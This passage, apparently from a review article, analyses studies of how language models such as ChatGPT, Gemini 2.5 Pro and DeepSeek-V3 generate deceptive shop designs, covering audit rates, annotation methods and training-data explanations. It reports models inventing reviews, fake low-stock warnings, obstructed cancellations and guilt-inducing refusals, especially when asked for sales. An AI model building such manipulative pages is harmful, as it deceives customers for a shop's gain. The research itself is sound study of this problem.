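The models are also hard to rank, because their order in the table depends on the type of deceptive design. DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest overall rate, mainly because it used less emphasis and much less social pressure. But it forced an extra action on customers about twice as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro and obstructed them twice as often. GPT-4.1 used obstruction only once, compared with 15 times for Grok 3 Beta, but it used the most social engineering. Gemini had the highest total, yet a customer might reasonably prefer its prominent buttons to a DeepSeek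 form that can't be closed.

Only two of the six pairwise differences between models were statistically significant. Testing six pairs makes it more likely that one will look significant by luck, so the researchers divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by six, giving about 0.0083. By this standard, DeepSeek-V3 had a significantly lower rate than Gemini 2.5 Pro ($p = 0.0008$) and Grok 3 Beta ($p = 0.0010$). Its difference from GPT-4.1 was not significant ($p = 0.0252$), and neither were the differences among the other three models.

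### What a sales instruction adds

In the preprint, the business version of the system prompt added one sentence telling the model to keep the company's interests in mind, "like increasing conversion rate, basket size, and number of purchases". The conversion rate is the share of visitors who do what the shop wants, usually buy something. The user version instead added a sentence that mentioned autonomy, flexibility and consistency. Neither sentence made a clear difference. Deceptive patterns appeared in 40.4% of components with the business sentence, 36.5% with neither sentence and 33.7% with the user sentence.

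The nine business rules in the larger audit, with aims such as bigger orders and returning visitors, had a much clearer effect.

| Instructions | With a pattern (of 360) | Instances | Instances per deceptive component |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Seven usability rules | 168 (46.7%) | 263 | 1.6 |
| No stated interest | 189 (52.5%) | 294 | 1.6 |
| Nine business rules | 246 (68.3%) | 504 | 2.0 |

The business rules increased the number of deceptive components by 30% and the number of deceptive pattern instances by 71%, because deceptive components also contained more patterns on average. The share of components that are deceptive therefore understates the effect.

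The business rules added 210 instances, almost all of them visible sales tactics. Of these, 175 were interface interference and 31 were social engineering. Forced action, sneaking and obstruction together rose by only four. ChatGPT also tended to use conspicuous tactics when people asked it for more sales.

So the missing exits and compulsory steps were already there without a sales instruction. Some may have nothing to do with selling. A model can leave out a close button because the request didn't mention one, much as an inexperienced developer might forget it. Under definitions based on effect, the omission still counts as deceptive, because the customer is stuck whatever the cause. But an oversight is weaker evidence that a model has learned to favor the shop over the customer than a bright button with a rationale about benefits is.

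The preprint may have missed an effect that was clear a year later because nine specific rules influence a model more than one general sentence, or because its sample was too small. It had only 104 components for each version of the instructions. Its estimate of the business effect, a rise of 3.8 percentage points, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −9 to +17 points if one treats the components as independent. The later rise of 15.8 points lies inside that interval, and a study of the preprint's size would fail to detect a real effect that large about one time in three.

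The two audits therefore don't contradict each other. They also don't show that longer instructions have a stronger effect, because no model received both the single sentence and the nine rules. A fairly small study could settle this by giving both sets of instructions to the same model, with the same page parts and annotators.

The rate was 5.8 points lower with the usability rules than with no stated interest, but the difference was not significant ($p = 0.12$). The data are compatible with both no effect and a drop of about 13 points. Chen and colleagues point out that the same design can improve usability and pressure customers. Their rules called for visible functions, efficient tasks and little friction, and some models made functions visible with banners in vivid colour gradients. Making a button easy to find helps customers only if that button is important to them.

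A business instruction can also influence a page without the user's knowledge. The researchers put such instructions in the system prompt, which the user often doesn't see. A company that offers an automatic shop builder could tell the model to increase sales, and a customer who typed only "make me a membership page" would get a page shaped by that instruction.

### The case for blaming reasoning

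Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 Beta had the two highest rates of deceptive design, and Chen and colleagues describe both as reasoning-oriented. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The researchers cite earlier work in which such steps helped a model refine a deceptive strategy, and they suggest that models built for complex reasoning may also be better at sophisticated deception in web design.

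Four models are too few to show that reasoning affects the rate of deceptive designs. If it had no effect, the two reasoning models would still take the top two places one time in six. The four models also came from different companies, and differences in their training data or later training could also explain the order. GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, didn't differ significantly from either of the two models above it. The clearest result is DeepSeek-V3's low rate, which is little evidence about the effect of reasoning.

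It isn't certain that two of the four models were reasoning models, because Grok 3 Beta may not have been one. xAI's launch announcement, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), advertises a model that can think for seconds to minutes before answering. But the technology site Notebookcheck lists plain Grok 3 Beta as a non-reasoning model and calls the reasoning version Grok 3 Beta (Think). If the audit used the plain version, Gemini was the only reasoning model in it.

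The types of deceptive pattern Gemini produced also fit the hypothesis poorly. Long reasoning should help most with schemes that need several steps, such as a cancellation process that leads nowhere. But Gemini produced only seven cases of obstruction and seven of sneaking, fewer than DeepSeek-V3 in both categories. Its high total came from visual emphasis, which needs one line of CSS and no planning. In a smaller follow-up study, Gemini also responded well to instructions against deception, whereas DeepSeek hardly changed.

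Running the same model with its reasoning switched on and off would give better evidence. *DarkBench+*, published by Liu, Jing and colleagues at the AAAI conference in 2026, made such comparisons in a test of nearly 40 models. The researchers wrote 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English and had three other models vote on whether each reply contained a manipulative pattern. Switching on reasoning had mixed results, and some models became slightly worse. A reasoning version of Claude Opus 4 had the best result, giving manipulative replies to 11.7% of the English prompts. The worst model, Gemma 3 27B, did so for 43.6%.

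Liu and colleagues nevertheless warn about reasoning, because ten reasoning models showed misleading logic or false authority in about 27% of tests designed to provoke it. The tests examined the models' written reasoning, so they couldn't include non-reasoning models for comparison. The study makes a general link between reasoning and manipulation less likely, but it tests conversation, not web design. The most common pattern was "user retention", which appeared in more than 70% of the relevant replies, and a model that tries to keep users talking may still write a checkout page without deceptive patterns.

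### The models nobody has audited

Both audits tested models that are now old, so the rates for current models are unknown. For each company in the larger audit, the latest model with a published rate for web components is GPT-4.1 (OpenAI), Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google), V3 (DeepSeek) and Grok 3 Beta (xAI). That audit included no Claude model, so the most recent figure for Anthropic is the preprint's 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

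Newer models may produce deceptive designs more or less often than older ones did. They may more closely follow the instruction to resemble a real shop, and real shops use these patterns. They may also be better at detecting that a cancellation page with no way to cancel doesn't work. The old percentages don't show which change is larger, so they are a poor basis for choosing between today's models.

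Later research on generated pages has mostly addressed other questions. In *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning*, Mehta, Alse and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to find 19 kinds of design fault, five of them deceptive patterns. They had a language model, Qwen3-8B, rewrite real web pages as clean ones, then inserted known faults for the detector to find. A larger model first had to identify faults already present in some of the supposedly clean pages. Qwen3-8B therefore also produced faulty pages, but the paper doesn't report how often this happened or how many of the faults were deceptive.

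A detector like this could greatly reduce the work of auditing every new model, since people labelled all 1,080 components by hand. On a scale where 100% means no missed faults and no false alarms, the trained detector scored 97% for hidden costs and for refusals worded to cause guilt. Its lowest score was 55%, for misdirection, where one option visually overpowers another. Visual emphasis was the most common problem in the components that Chen and colleagues examined, so an automatic count could make a new model look better than it is.

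Another research gap is the tools people use to build websites, because these add their own system prompts, templates and code libraries to a model. In *Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting?*, a proposal published in June 2026, Lin plans to compare Cursor, which edits a project's code; v0, which generates visual layouts; and Framer AI, which builds whole sites for beginners. Each tool would create 50 designs for each of four kinds of prompt, 600 in all. The first kind is neutral, the second asks for sales and customer retention, the third asks for something experimental, and the fourth openly asks for manipulation.

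Lin would also weight each pattern by the harm it could do. A refusal option worded to make customers feel guilty would add one point to a tool's score, an obstructive process three, and an item slipped into the basket five. The audits by Chen and colleagues count a component the same whichever of these patterns it contains. Lin's proposal has no results yet, so it is unknown whether a shop builder's instructions and templates make the underlying model's designs more or less deceptive.

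## How researchers decide that a generated design is deceptive

Every percentage so far depends on people judging whether something on a page was deceptive. Some cases are easy to judge, such as a claim of 10,000 sales by a shop that doesn't exist. Careful people disagree about others, such as a bright button or a missing privacy link. These disputed cases matter more for the large audit than for the ChatGPT study, where the final pages would still average three patterns each without them.

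### From code to label

In their preprint, Chen and colleagues used a program to open each code file in a browser and save a screenshot, which was much easier to judge than the code. Annotators then gave each component labels from a fixed list, which in the larger audit followed the classification by Gray and colleagues.

The researchers first tried the method on 30 components and disagreed a lot. They then wrote a handbook on how to apply the labels, and their agreement improved.

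The preprint describes one such disagreement, about a label for components that treat some customers better than others when this suits the shop. One designer thought the label could hardly apply, because a model writes one component at a time and there are no groups of customers to compare. Another pointed to discounts that only new customers or people about to cancel would get. In the end, 11 components received the label. A written rule can settle this kind of dispute, because the designers disagreed about what the label meant and had not overlooked anything on the screen.

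The larger audit counted a pattern only if at least two annotators found it in the same component. Suppose one annotator objects to the colour of a button on a membership form, another to the missing price and a third to the compulsory phone number. All three consider the form deceptive, but no label gets two votes, so the form counts as clean. In the preprint, the designers voted on whether a component had any pattern, so the same form would have counted as deceptive. The larger audit's rule was stricter, so it can't explain why the overall rate rose from 37% to 55.8%.

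### What an agreement score of 0.82 means

Chen and colleagues report an average agreement of 0.82 on a measure called Krippendorff's alpha. This doesn't mean that the annotators agreed on 82% of the components. Alpha compares how much they differed with how much they would have differed by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average difference between annotators who looked at the same component, and $D_e$ is the average difference expected if they had assigned the same labels at random. As with Cohen's kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so a score of 0.82 means the annotators differed 18% as much as they would have by chance.

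Since a component can have several labels, two people can also partly agree. The researchers measured this with the Jaccard distance, where $A$ and $B$ are the sets of labels that two annotators chose:

$$d(A,B) = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If one annotator chooses "visual prominence" and "forced registration" for a form and another chooses only "visual prominence", they share one of two labels, and the distance between their answers is 0.5. A measure that required an exact match would count this as complete disagreement.

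Researchers commonly treat an alpha of 0.8 or more as reliable. But alpha measures how consistently annotators label designs, so it can be high even when their labels are wrong. For example, a handbook rule that every brightly coloured button counts as deceptive will raise alpha whether or not the buttons mislead anyone, because all the annotators will follow it. An average can also hide large differences between components, because annotators have much less to disagree about in a search bar than in a membership form. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some components remained controversial to the end.

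### Agreement by discussion

Krauß and colleagues labelled the ChatGPT pages by discussion, so there is no such score for those pages. One of the three coders shared a screen and led the online meetings, and afterwards a researcher checked that the coders had used the labels the same way throughout.

They began with 25 labels from the existing classification and added a new one when they had met a tactic more than three times in the 40 pages. This is how discounts, first-place positioning, disguised sign-ups and invented product comparisons got onto the list. (The published table has only two invented comparisons, perhaps because it counts each type once per page.)

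Discussion suits a small number of complicated pages. Someone who notices that The Schu has an exact price and its rivals have only a vague range can point this out to the others, whereas a vote would discard what only one person saw. But nobody can tell how much the result depended on these three people, or on who argued best. Krauß and colleagues also don't say whether the coders knew which pages came first and which came last. Coders who expect a final page to be worse may look harder for faults. This expectation can't explain a rise from no testimonials to 11, but it could influence whether they count a slightly larger picture as visual prominence.

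### One plain form, several arguments

Most of the disputes can arise over a very simple component. This form is an invented example:

```html
<section class="signup">
  <h2>Get 10% off your first order</h2>
  <form>
    <label>Email <input type="email" name="email" required></label>
    <button style="background:#e65100; color:white">Sign me up</button>
  </form>
</section>
```

A generated pop-up might have a bright orange button, a discount, no link to a privacy policy and no way to close it. An annotator could find four deceptive patterns in it or none, depending on the rules.

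Gray and colleagues define interface interference as privileging some actions over others in a way that confuses users or makes relevant options harder to find. This form offers no alternative to the orange button, so the button doesn't obviously do either. The case for interface interference would be much stronger if the form also had a pale grey "No thanks" option.

In the preprint, the annotators objected to both bright "Keep Membership" buttons on cancellation pages and bright "Add to Cart" buttons on product pages. The first works against customers who came to cancel, while many people on a product page are looking for that button. Colour can also mislead more directly. One component showed the price of a $29.99 water bottle in red, as if the bottle were on sale.

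The larger audit has a separate label for colour, "color psychology", which isn't among the 65 patterns in the classification. The classification does include "visual prominence", but that pattern comes from European guidelines on data protection in social media, which called it "look over there". Applying it to a shoe or a basket button takes it well beyond that original context.

Some signs of deception can be measured. Lin proposes that software check the contrast of text and compare the sizes of the "Accept" and "Decline" buttons before a person judges the page. This would make the labels more consistent, but someone would still have to decide how large a difference in button size counts as deceptive.

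Krauß and colleagues' label "(Fake) Discount" can apply even when the shop really takes 10% off. It covers discounts that promote one product over others and lure customers into quick, uninformed decisions. The classification already had a separate label, "reference pricing", for misleading former prices. In one ChatGPT session, the page showed an old price crossed out beside a new one, although the fictitious shop had never charged either. The researchers point out that nobody can check whether invented prices and offers are correct.

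First-place positioning, another of Krauß and colleagues' additions, has a similar problem. Some item has to come first in every list, and a shop that puts its own shoe there isn't hiding the others. The order becomes misleading if the page falsely presents it as, for example, a ranking by customer rating. Krauß and colleagues themselves call all four additions "arguable".

In the preprint, annotators counted 24 components as hiding information because a newsletter or membership form had no terms of service or privacy policy. A real site might link to these in its footer, but the models had to supply only one part of a page, without a footer, and the annotators assessed it as if nothing surrounded it.

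It is also hard to decide which omissions count. The form doesn't mention returns or delivery times either. An annotator needs some idea of what a sign-up form should contain before calling anything missing. *Beyond Dark Patterns* (2023) proposes that organisations write down such standards in catalogues. Under its definition, a design is a dark pattern if it lacks functionality that the standard version has and the difference benefits the system's owner or designer at the user's expense.

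By this test, a basket that nobody can remove anything from is clearly a dark pattern. The orange button isn't, because it does everything a standard button does. Whether the privacy link is one depends on the catalogue. Different organisations may adopt different standards, but writing them down would at least let people argue about them before anyone labels a thousand components.

A missing close button matters only if the form covers the page. Chen and colleagues judged pop-ups by whether they left the customer with no way back, but an annotator must first know that the form is a pop-up. Sometimes the CSS shows this, for example by fixing the form over the whole window. In the preprint, the form's position didn't show whether it was a pop-up, because the system prompt required every component to sit 20 pixels below the top of the window.

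### An invented review that nobody will read

None of the pages in either study went online, so a false review on one of them couldn't deceive a customer. The labels therefore describe the effect the pages would have if someone published them unchanged.

ChatGPT wrote finished testimonials, and the coders counted them as deceptive. Designers often fill mock-ups with sample text, and a model can do the same, but it could use a placeholder such as "[customer review here]", which nobody would mistake for a review.

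Chen and colleagues' system prompt prohibited generic placeholder text, so a model that had to build a ratings component had little choice but to make up ratings. The annotators apparently accepted the made-up ratings, since the larger audit included 72 ratings components but reports no invented endorsements like those on the ChatGPT pages. In the preprint, the designers did object to ten components with positive reviews, but only because the components didn't explain why the shop had selected those reviews.

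So the ChatGPT study counted invented praise as a deceptive pattern, while the audit apparently accepted it as sample content. Each choice makes sense, because the ChatGPT participants hadn't asked for reviews and the audit's prompt practically required made-up content. But the difference makes the two studies' figures for social engineering hard to compare.

### What design rationales add and how they can mislead

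A screenshot doesn't show when a component appears or what happens after a click. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) tests AI agents on the portals where Californians can request their personal data. It requires an auditor to use the page and record addresses and text along the way, so that a person can verify the finding. The annotators in the larger audit could learn little from using components that had no JavaScript, so they relied on the design rationales. Chen and colleagues say these rationales revealed the many colour cues and forced registrations that earlier studies hadn't reported.

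However, asking what triggers a component assumes that something does. If a researcher asked this about the orange form, a model might answer that it opens five seconds after a visitor arrives, even though nothing in the code makes it do so. An annotator who accepted that answer would mistake an ordinary section of the page for a pop-up with no close button. The ban on JavaScript made this worse because code without JavaScript could rarely contain such a trigger, so annotators couldn't check the answer against the code.

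An invented trigger still has some value as evidence, because a developer who reads it may build it, and the model might have written it unasked if it had been allowed to use JavaScript. Researchers could test the second possibility by requesting the same components, allowing JavaScript and not asking about triggers. They could also label every component twice, once before reading the rationale and once after, and publish both counts.

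A model's explanation of its design can also skew the label. Intent is not part of the classification, and an orange button has the same effect on customers whether the explanation cites readability or sales. If the label depends on the explanation, a model that gives sales reasons will get a higher count than one that gives accessibility reasons for the same button. Some of the differences between models in the larger audit may therefore come from how they describe their designs.

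### Counting again without the disputed patterns

Readers can use the published tables to estimate roughly how much the disputed categories matter. For the ChatGPT study, they can exclude visual prominence and first-place positioning, and then discounts as well.

| Instances counted | 20 first pages | 20 final pages |
|---|---:|---:|
| All patterns | 8 | 101 |
| Without visual prominence and first-place positioning | 1 | 78 |
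| Without discounts either | 1 | 60 |

A stricter definition makes the contrast between first and final pages sharper. Under it, the first pages have only a single pattern, on one page out of 20. The final pages still have three patterns each on average, including testimonials, deadlines and claims about low stock.

The totals don't show how many final pages would become clean, because they don't show which patterns occurred together. But if the researchers counted each type once per page, at most nine pages could become clean. Every product page had at least four types, and the recount removes only three, so all ten would remain deceptive. Testimonials appeared on 11 pages, so at least one newsletter page would also remain deceptive. The newsletter page from session 21 could become clean, since it had only one pattern.

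The larger audit depends more on its disputed categories. Colour cues account for 226 of its 1,061 instances and hidden information for 114, together 32% of the total. Removing both categories would leave 721 instances, but the share of components counted as deceptive could fall a lot or not at all.

If the 340 instances of colour cues and hidden information were not counted, the share of components judged deceptive would be between 27.5% and 55.8%. It would stay at 55.8% if every one of those instances occurred in a component that also had another pattern that still counted. The lower figure assumes that removing the instances cleared as many components as possible. Of the 603 deceptive components, 273 had just one pattern. Removing 340 instances could clear all 273, and the remaining 67 instances could clear another 33 components that had two each, leaving 297 deceptive components. The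 researchers could calculate the actual figure from their labels for each component.

The disputed categories also contain serious cases, so neither recount is a corrected result. In the preprint, four of the components that hid information listed add-ons without prices, and two more advertised a free first month of membership without details of the later charges. Removing the whole category to exclude the missing privacy links also removes these six components.

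### Why ChatGPT's first pages looked cleaner than the components

Six of the 20 first pages (30%) had a deceptive pattern, compared with 52.5% of the components that Chen and colleagues requested without any stated interest. The lower rate for pages is unexpected, because a whole page has more room for deceptive patterns than a single component.

Chance may explain some of the gap, because with only 20 pages the true share could be as high as 54%. The choice of page parts matters too. The audit included deal banners and membership forms, which nearly always had a deceptive pattern, but the ChatGPT participants asked for neither. The studies also used different models, and the audit's instruction to resemble a real shop may have encouraged sales tactics.

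The labels probably explain much of the remaining difference between the studies. The 16 types of pattern on the ChatGPT pages don't include hidden information, so a checkout page could count as free of deceptive patterns even if its newsletter box had no privacy link. The results for the two kinds of page are consistent with this. Five of the ten product overviews had a pattern, not far below the 61% of product lists in the larger audit (a figure that includes components with business instructions). But only one of the ten checkout pages had one, whereas the audit's annotators found many problems in sign-ups and account forms.

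The two percentages therefore do not show that the newer models are more deceptive than ChatGPT was, or that a model behaves worse when it builds one part at a time.

### The case for counting broadly

Krauß and colleagues defend their four additions by pointing out that ChatGPT included them explicitly to steer customers towards the shop's goals. This describes the replies fairly, but the argument relies on intent, so it fits Brignull's original definition better than the later ones, which don't require intent.

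Their other argument for a broad view, that a fixed list of known tricks will miss new ones, is more convincing. After the study, the researchers asked ChatGPT for deceptive designs outside its existing knowledge, and it proposed eight. One was a timer of a few seconds on a trivial action, such as swiping to accept a free trial. The proposals partly varied existing patterns, but they often added a new mechanism. The researchers therefore want AI companies to restrict models' knowledge of how to steer users in general, not only their knowledge of named patterns. They admit that this could also stop a model from making a page easier to use or more inclusive.

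Mild patterns can also add up. A customer can easily ignore any one of a large picture, a pulsing border or a place at the top of the list. If one shoe has all three and a discount, the customer may barely notice the other shoes. A pattern that would be trivial in one shop also matters more when a model produces it, because, as Chen and colleagues argue, automated code generation can reproduce it on a large scale.

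Chen and colleagues mostly accept the charge of subjectivity. They write that whether some components count as deceptive could depend on the annotator's interpretation and perceptions, and they suggest studying these disagreements directly. The audit may therefore have counted some harmless components as deceptive. They also note that it may have missed some deceptive patterns, because components without JavaScript can't show those that depend on more dynamic behaviour.

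The main problem with counting broadly is that a single number covers both a made-up stock warning and an orange button. Weighting patterns by severity would help only if the weights reflect the harm. In Lin's draft, an orange button that counts as interface interference would weigh three times as much as the wording "No thanks, I like paying full price". It would be more informative to report one total for false claims, hidden charges and blocked exits, and another for emphasis.

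Emphasised buttons would still be worth counting, even where they harm nobody, because they can reveal a norm of favouring the shop. One bright button shows very little, but a model that brightens "Join" on the sign-up page and "Keep Membership" on the cancellation page has favoured the shop both times, even though the customer wanted to join on the first page and cancel on the second. An audit could test for this by recording whether each emphasised button favours the shop or the customer, and comparing how often models emphasise "Cancel" when the customer came to cancel.

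## Whether the patterns come from training data

Both research teams point to training data as a possible reason that models favour the shop. Krauß and colleagues write that their results should surprise nobody, since AI tends to reproduce the biased patterns in its data. Chen and colleagues suggest that models fall back on eye-catching elements "perhaps because such patterns are frequent in their training data". Neither team examined or changed a training set, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

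Removing deceptive shop pages from the training data would help reduce these patterns if models copy them from those pages, but it would do little if the patterns come from marketing guides or the wording of the request.

### The argument and its gaps

The argument has three steps. Shopping sites contain deceptive patterns, models learn from shopping sites, and models therefore reproduce the patterns as normal design.

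The first step, that existing websites contain deceptive patterns, is well supported. Mathur and colleagues found them on about 11% of shopping sites, and more often on popular ones. Krauß and colleagues cite Brignull's later point that designers copy whatever seems to work for successful sites. Language models that learned from these sites would be continuing the same practice.

A model can produce a deceptive page by imitating an honest one. A real shop that displays "Only 3 left" may take the number from its stock records, and its reviews may come from customers. A model that copies the page has no stock records or customers, so it makes up the number and the reviews.

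The second step is plausible but vague, because learning from shopping sites could mean learning their wording or learning their design. AI companies seldom disclose their training data in detail. Many training sets keep only the readable text of a web page and discard the code, so they would include a low-stock warning but not the styling that makes a decline link pale. Models probably learn much of their HTML and CSS from public code collections, which may hold more templates, tutorials and practice projects than working pages from large retailers. A model could therefore pick up sales phrases from real shops and page layouts from code that was never used in one.

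The third step has the largest gap, because a design's frequency in the training data isn't enough to explain when a model uses it. A model that had only learned how shops look would add a low-stock message about as often as shops do. The crawl found such messages on 581 of 11,286 shops, or about 5%. At that rate, a set of 20 pages would include about one with a low-stock message, and about a third of such sets would include none.

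ChatGPT's 20 first pages contained none, which is consistent with a rate of 5%. But the final pages contained seven, and at that rate the chance of so many is only about four in 100,000. The crawl missed some messages, but even at a rate of 10% the chance is only about one in 400. The shops in the training data were the same for both sets of pages while the requests had changed, so an explanation from training data has to include how the model responds to a request for more sales.

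### Five routes to a deceptive page

Copying is one of at least five ways in which a pattern could get onto a generated page.

| Route | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The model copies shop pages | The same mix of patterns as on real shops, even when nobody mentions sales |
| The model applies marketing advice it has read | Standard sales tactics when the request names a sales goal, explained in marketing terms |
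| The model works out what would serve the goal | More patterns the harder the request pushes, even for goals that marketing guides don't cover |
| The model obeys an instruction to resemble a real shop | Fewer patterns without the instruction |
| The model leaves things out of unfinished code | Gaps that hurt the shop as often as the customer, whatever the goal |

Several causes can contribute to the deceptive patterns on a single page, and some depend on each other. Marketing advice is also training data, so evidence that models draw on it supports a broad version of the training-data argument but weakens the claim that models copy online shops. A model also needs some knowledge of which tactics increase sales before it can design a page for that goal.

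The last route doesn't require a commercial motive. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) examined software that people had built by describing it to AI agents. About nine in ten of the publicly deployed applications had at least one security vulnerability, often because of broken access control, which lets people reach things they shouldn't. Shops don't profit from these vulnerabilities, which the study traces to defects in the agents' memory, objectives and knowledge. Asking the agents for production-ready software was among the most effective remedies.

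A missing close button or privacy link may have the same kind of cause. That would fit the finding that the business rules had only a small effect on forced action and obstruction. Omission can't explain a bright "Keep Membership" button or an invented sales figure, because the model has to add those.

### The comparison with human-made shops

Chen and colleagues compared the patterns in their components with those the 2019 crawl found on real shops. If models simply copied shops, the proportions of each pattern should be similar. The last column below adds the patterns in the final pages from the ChatGPT study, counted from its published table.

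| Share of all instances | Real shops | Generated components | ChatGPT's final pages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Social engineering | 91.0% | 14.0% | 56.4% |
| Interface interference | 5.6% | 63.2% | 29.7% |
| Sneaking, obstruction and forced action | 3.5% | 22.8% | 13.9% |
| **Number of instances** | **1,818** | **1,061** | **101** |

The components look almost the opposite of the real shops. Chen and colleagues conclude that models are more likely than human designers to use interface interference, and that people use it more selectively, but the comparison is too uneven to support this.

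The crawl grouped text, so it would have missed nearly all of the 226 colour cues among the generated instances. But that doesn't explain the whole difference. With interface interference excluded from both columns, social engineering still makes up 96% of what remains on the real shops and only 38% in the components.

The two studies also covered different parts of a shop. The crawler wasn't designed to create accounts or cancel memberships, and it found compulsory registration on only six sites. In the audit, 242 of the 603 deceptive components (40%) came from the sign-in, account and membership parts, kinds of pages the crawler was unlikely to reach.

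Isolated components leave little room for social engineering, which may explain much of the difference. ChatGPT wrote whole pages, and its mix of patterns falls between the other two. The mix is closer to that of the real shops without visual prominence and first-place positioning, which a text crawl would mostly miss, and discounts, for which the crawl had no category. Of the 60 remaining instances, 65% are social engineering and 12% are interface interference. However, ChatGPT was also asked to increase sales, so page size isn't the only difference.

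Even the 91.0% share for social engineering depends on how the patterns are classified. It includes 169 decline options worded to shame the customer, a pattern that Gray and colleagues classify as social engineering. Mathur and colleagues had grouped this pattern with visual tricks and trick questions under "misdirection". With that grouping, social engineering falls to 81.7%, and the share of the category closest to interface interference rises to 14.9%.

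Chen and colleagues also cite the ChatGPT study as finding that interface interference was the most common strategy, but its table shows that social engineering was more common overall and that interface interference led only on the first pages. So the results for components support the claim that models lean towards interface interference, but the results for whole pages don't.

The comparison is therefore only weak evidence against copying. It is evidence against the simple idea that models paste the usual stock warnings and timers into whatever part of a shop they build. It provides little evidence about layout and colour, because nobody has measured how often real shops use them in the ways the audit counts.

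### Words that shops don't display

Models' explanations of their designs are better evidence of where the patterns come from. A shop that displays "Only two left" doesn't tell customers that it is using scarcity, but ChatGPT named the technique in session 8, when it referred to "psychological triggers like urgency, scarcity, social proof (reviews), and discount offers". Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given prompts from the same study, proposed to "use psychology (scarcity, social proof, reciprocity) to encourage sign-ups".

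This vocabulary comes from writing about selling, such as marketing guides and popular psychology, and the models can hardly have learned it from product pages. It may even come from criticism of deceptive design, because critics who warn against fake timers also have to explain why they work. Krauß and colleagues include this possibility in their version of the argument, mentioning training on "online knowledge" about the patterns as well as on web pages that contain them. They also note that ChatGPT's explanations agree with research on the subject.

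The timing of the patterns also fits learning from marketing advice better than copying product pages, since most appeared only after participants asked for better results. A guide to raising sales connects the tactics with that goal, while a product page displays them without stating their purpose.

Evidence from an older model suggests that habits in code can come from ordinary prose. OpenAI made Codex, a code-writing model, by training GPT-3 further on public code. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex wrote code comments with social biases like those of GPT-3. Researchers didn't find the same associations in the public code comments they inspected, so the biases probably came from GPT-3's earlier training on general text. A model could similarly write a countdown timer in HTML because of something it learned from a marketing blog.

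None of this shows whether the patterns come from marketing advice in the training data or from the model's own attempt to serve the goal. ChatGPT mostly used standard discounts, deadlines and praise, as one would expect if it had learned common marketing advice. But a model that reasoned about each shop from scratch might also choose discounts.

### An instruction to look like a real shop

Nobody asked the models for a particular deceptive pattern, but the system prompt in both audits told them to design a component that would "closely resemble a real-world e-commerce website widget". The preprint's prompt also allowed "adding necessary design elements that are not explicitly included in the widget description".

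Every version of the instructions included the request for resemblance, so that request can't explain why the business rules led to more patterns than the other versions did. But it could have raised the rate in all of them. In the baseline condition, 52.5% of components had a pattern, and the same models may include patterns less often when somebody simply asks for a sign-up form.

The instruction to resemble a real shop fits well with the training-data argument, since a model can follow it only if it has learned what real shops look like. But a model that follows it is showing how shops usually look rather than how this shop ought to look. An illustrator asked to draw a typical high street would likewise include the litter without recommending it.

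Models can produce deceptive pages without being instructed to imitate existing sites. The task given to the ChatGPT participants included no such instruction. They wrote their own requests, and all of them still ended up with a deceptive page.

### Common, effective or acceptable

Saying that a model has learned a design norm can mean it has learned that a design is common, effective, or acceptable. The experiments support these three claims to different degrees.

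The baseline components are the best evidence that models treat some patterns as common, because they were generated from a prompt for typical designs that didn't mention a sales goal. The many bright buttons and the sign-in forms that require registration first are consistent with this. Invented reviews and stock warnings are less consistent with it, because ChatGPT left them off every first page and so apparently didn't treat them as a standard part of a shop.

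The evidence that models associate the patterns with effectiveness is much stronger. For example, ChatGPT proposed reviews and testimonials to "reduce buyer hesitancy", and models added more patterns when given a sales goal. Nobody tested the pages on customers, so the patterns may not be effective.

There is least evidence on whether models class these patterns as acceptable. People sometimes use sales tricks they consider wrong, so a page alone doesn't reveal what its designer thought of it. Similarly, producing a pattern doesn't show that a model classes it as acceptable. Claude, for example, built an aggressive sign-up page while warning about its ethics.

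Whether a request calls the design deceptive also seems to matter. When Krauß and colleagues explicitly asked ChatGPT for new kinds of deceptive design, it displayed a warning first, which it almost never did when participants asked for more sales. ChatGPT seems to have associated disapproval with the word "deceptive", but not with the same sort of design when the request was about selling.

The design rationales in the larger audit suggest the opposite, because a model that links the shop's preferred button to a "beneficial action" is describing the design as good, not just effective. But the researchers had asked for a justification, and a model asked to justify a button will usually describe it favorably.

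A better test would compare what models recommend with what they build. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) examines whether the technologies that models recommend match those they use in code. To test web design the same way, researchers could ask a model whether a newsletter box should start ticked, then ask it for a checkout page in a separate conversation. A model that advises against a ticked box but writes one anyway has learned the rule without applying it. If it also recommends the ticked box, there is a much stronger case that it has learned to treat the pattern as acceptable.

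### Other things that models add without a request

Deceptive patterns are one example of a wider tendency in language models to add details that a request leaves out. In October 2026, the software developer Schipper gave 23 models the same three short programming tasks (*Nobody asked for it*, 2026). One was to build a small service for storing bookmarks, each with a web address, a title and optional tags. In 69 of 83 runs, the model also added a field for each bookmark's creation time, which the request hadn't mentioned. Two of the newest GPT models mostly kept to the requested fields.

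An unrequested addition doesn't by itself indicate that a model favours the shop, because some additions, such as a creation date, neither deceive anyone nor make anyone money. Additions would suggest favouritism if they consistently helped one side.

Schipper also tested whether each design choice reflected a shared convention or a model's own habit by comparing pairs of runs from the same model with pairs from different models. Both kinds of pair should agree equally often if models only follow shared conventions, but a model with its own habits will agree with itself more often than with other models.

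The same method would work for checkout pages. If all models pre-ticked the newsletter box at about the same rate, the behaviour would probably have a common source, such as overlapping training data. If one model did so far more often, the cause might be that company's own data or later training. Hints of both appear in the larger audit, where all four models favoured interface interference but differed widely in how often they used obstruction.

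Some unrequested choices have commercial consequences. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) describes research by Zhang and colleagues in which models favoured particular cloud providers. Some models replaced services in existing code without being asked. The paper also describes work by Gu and colleagues, who argue that models tend to use widely adopted libraries and overlook equivalent ones. Models would do this if they simply chose whatever they had seen most often.

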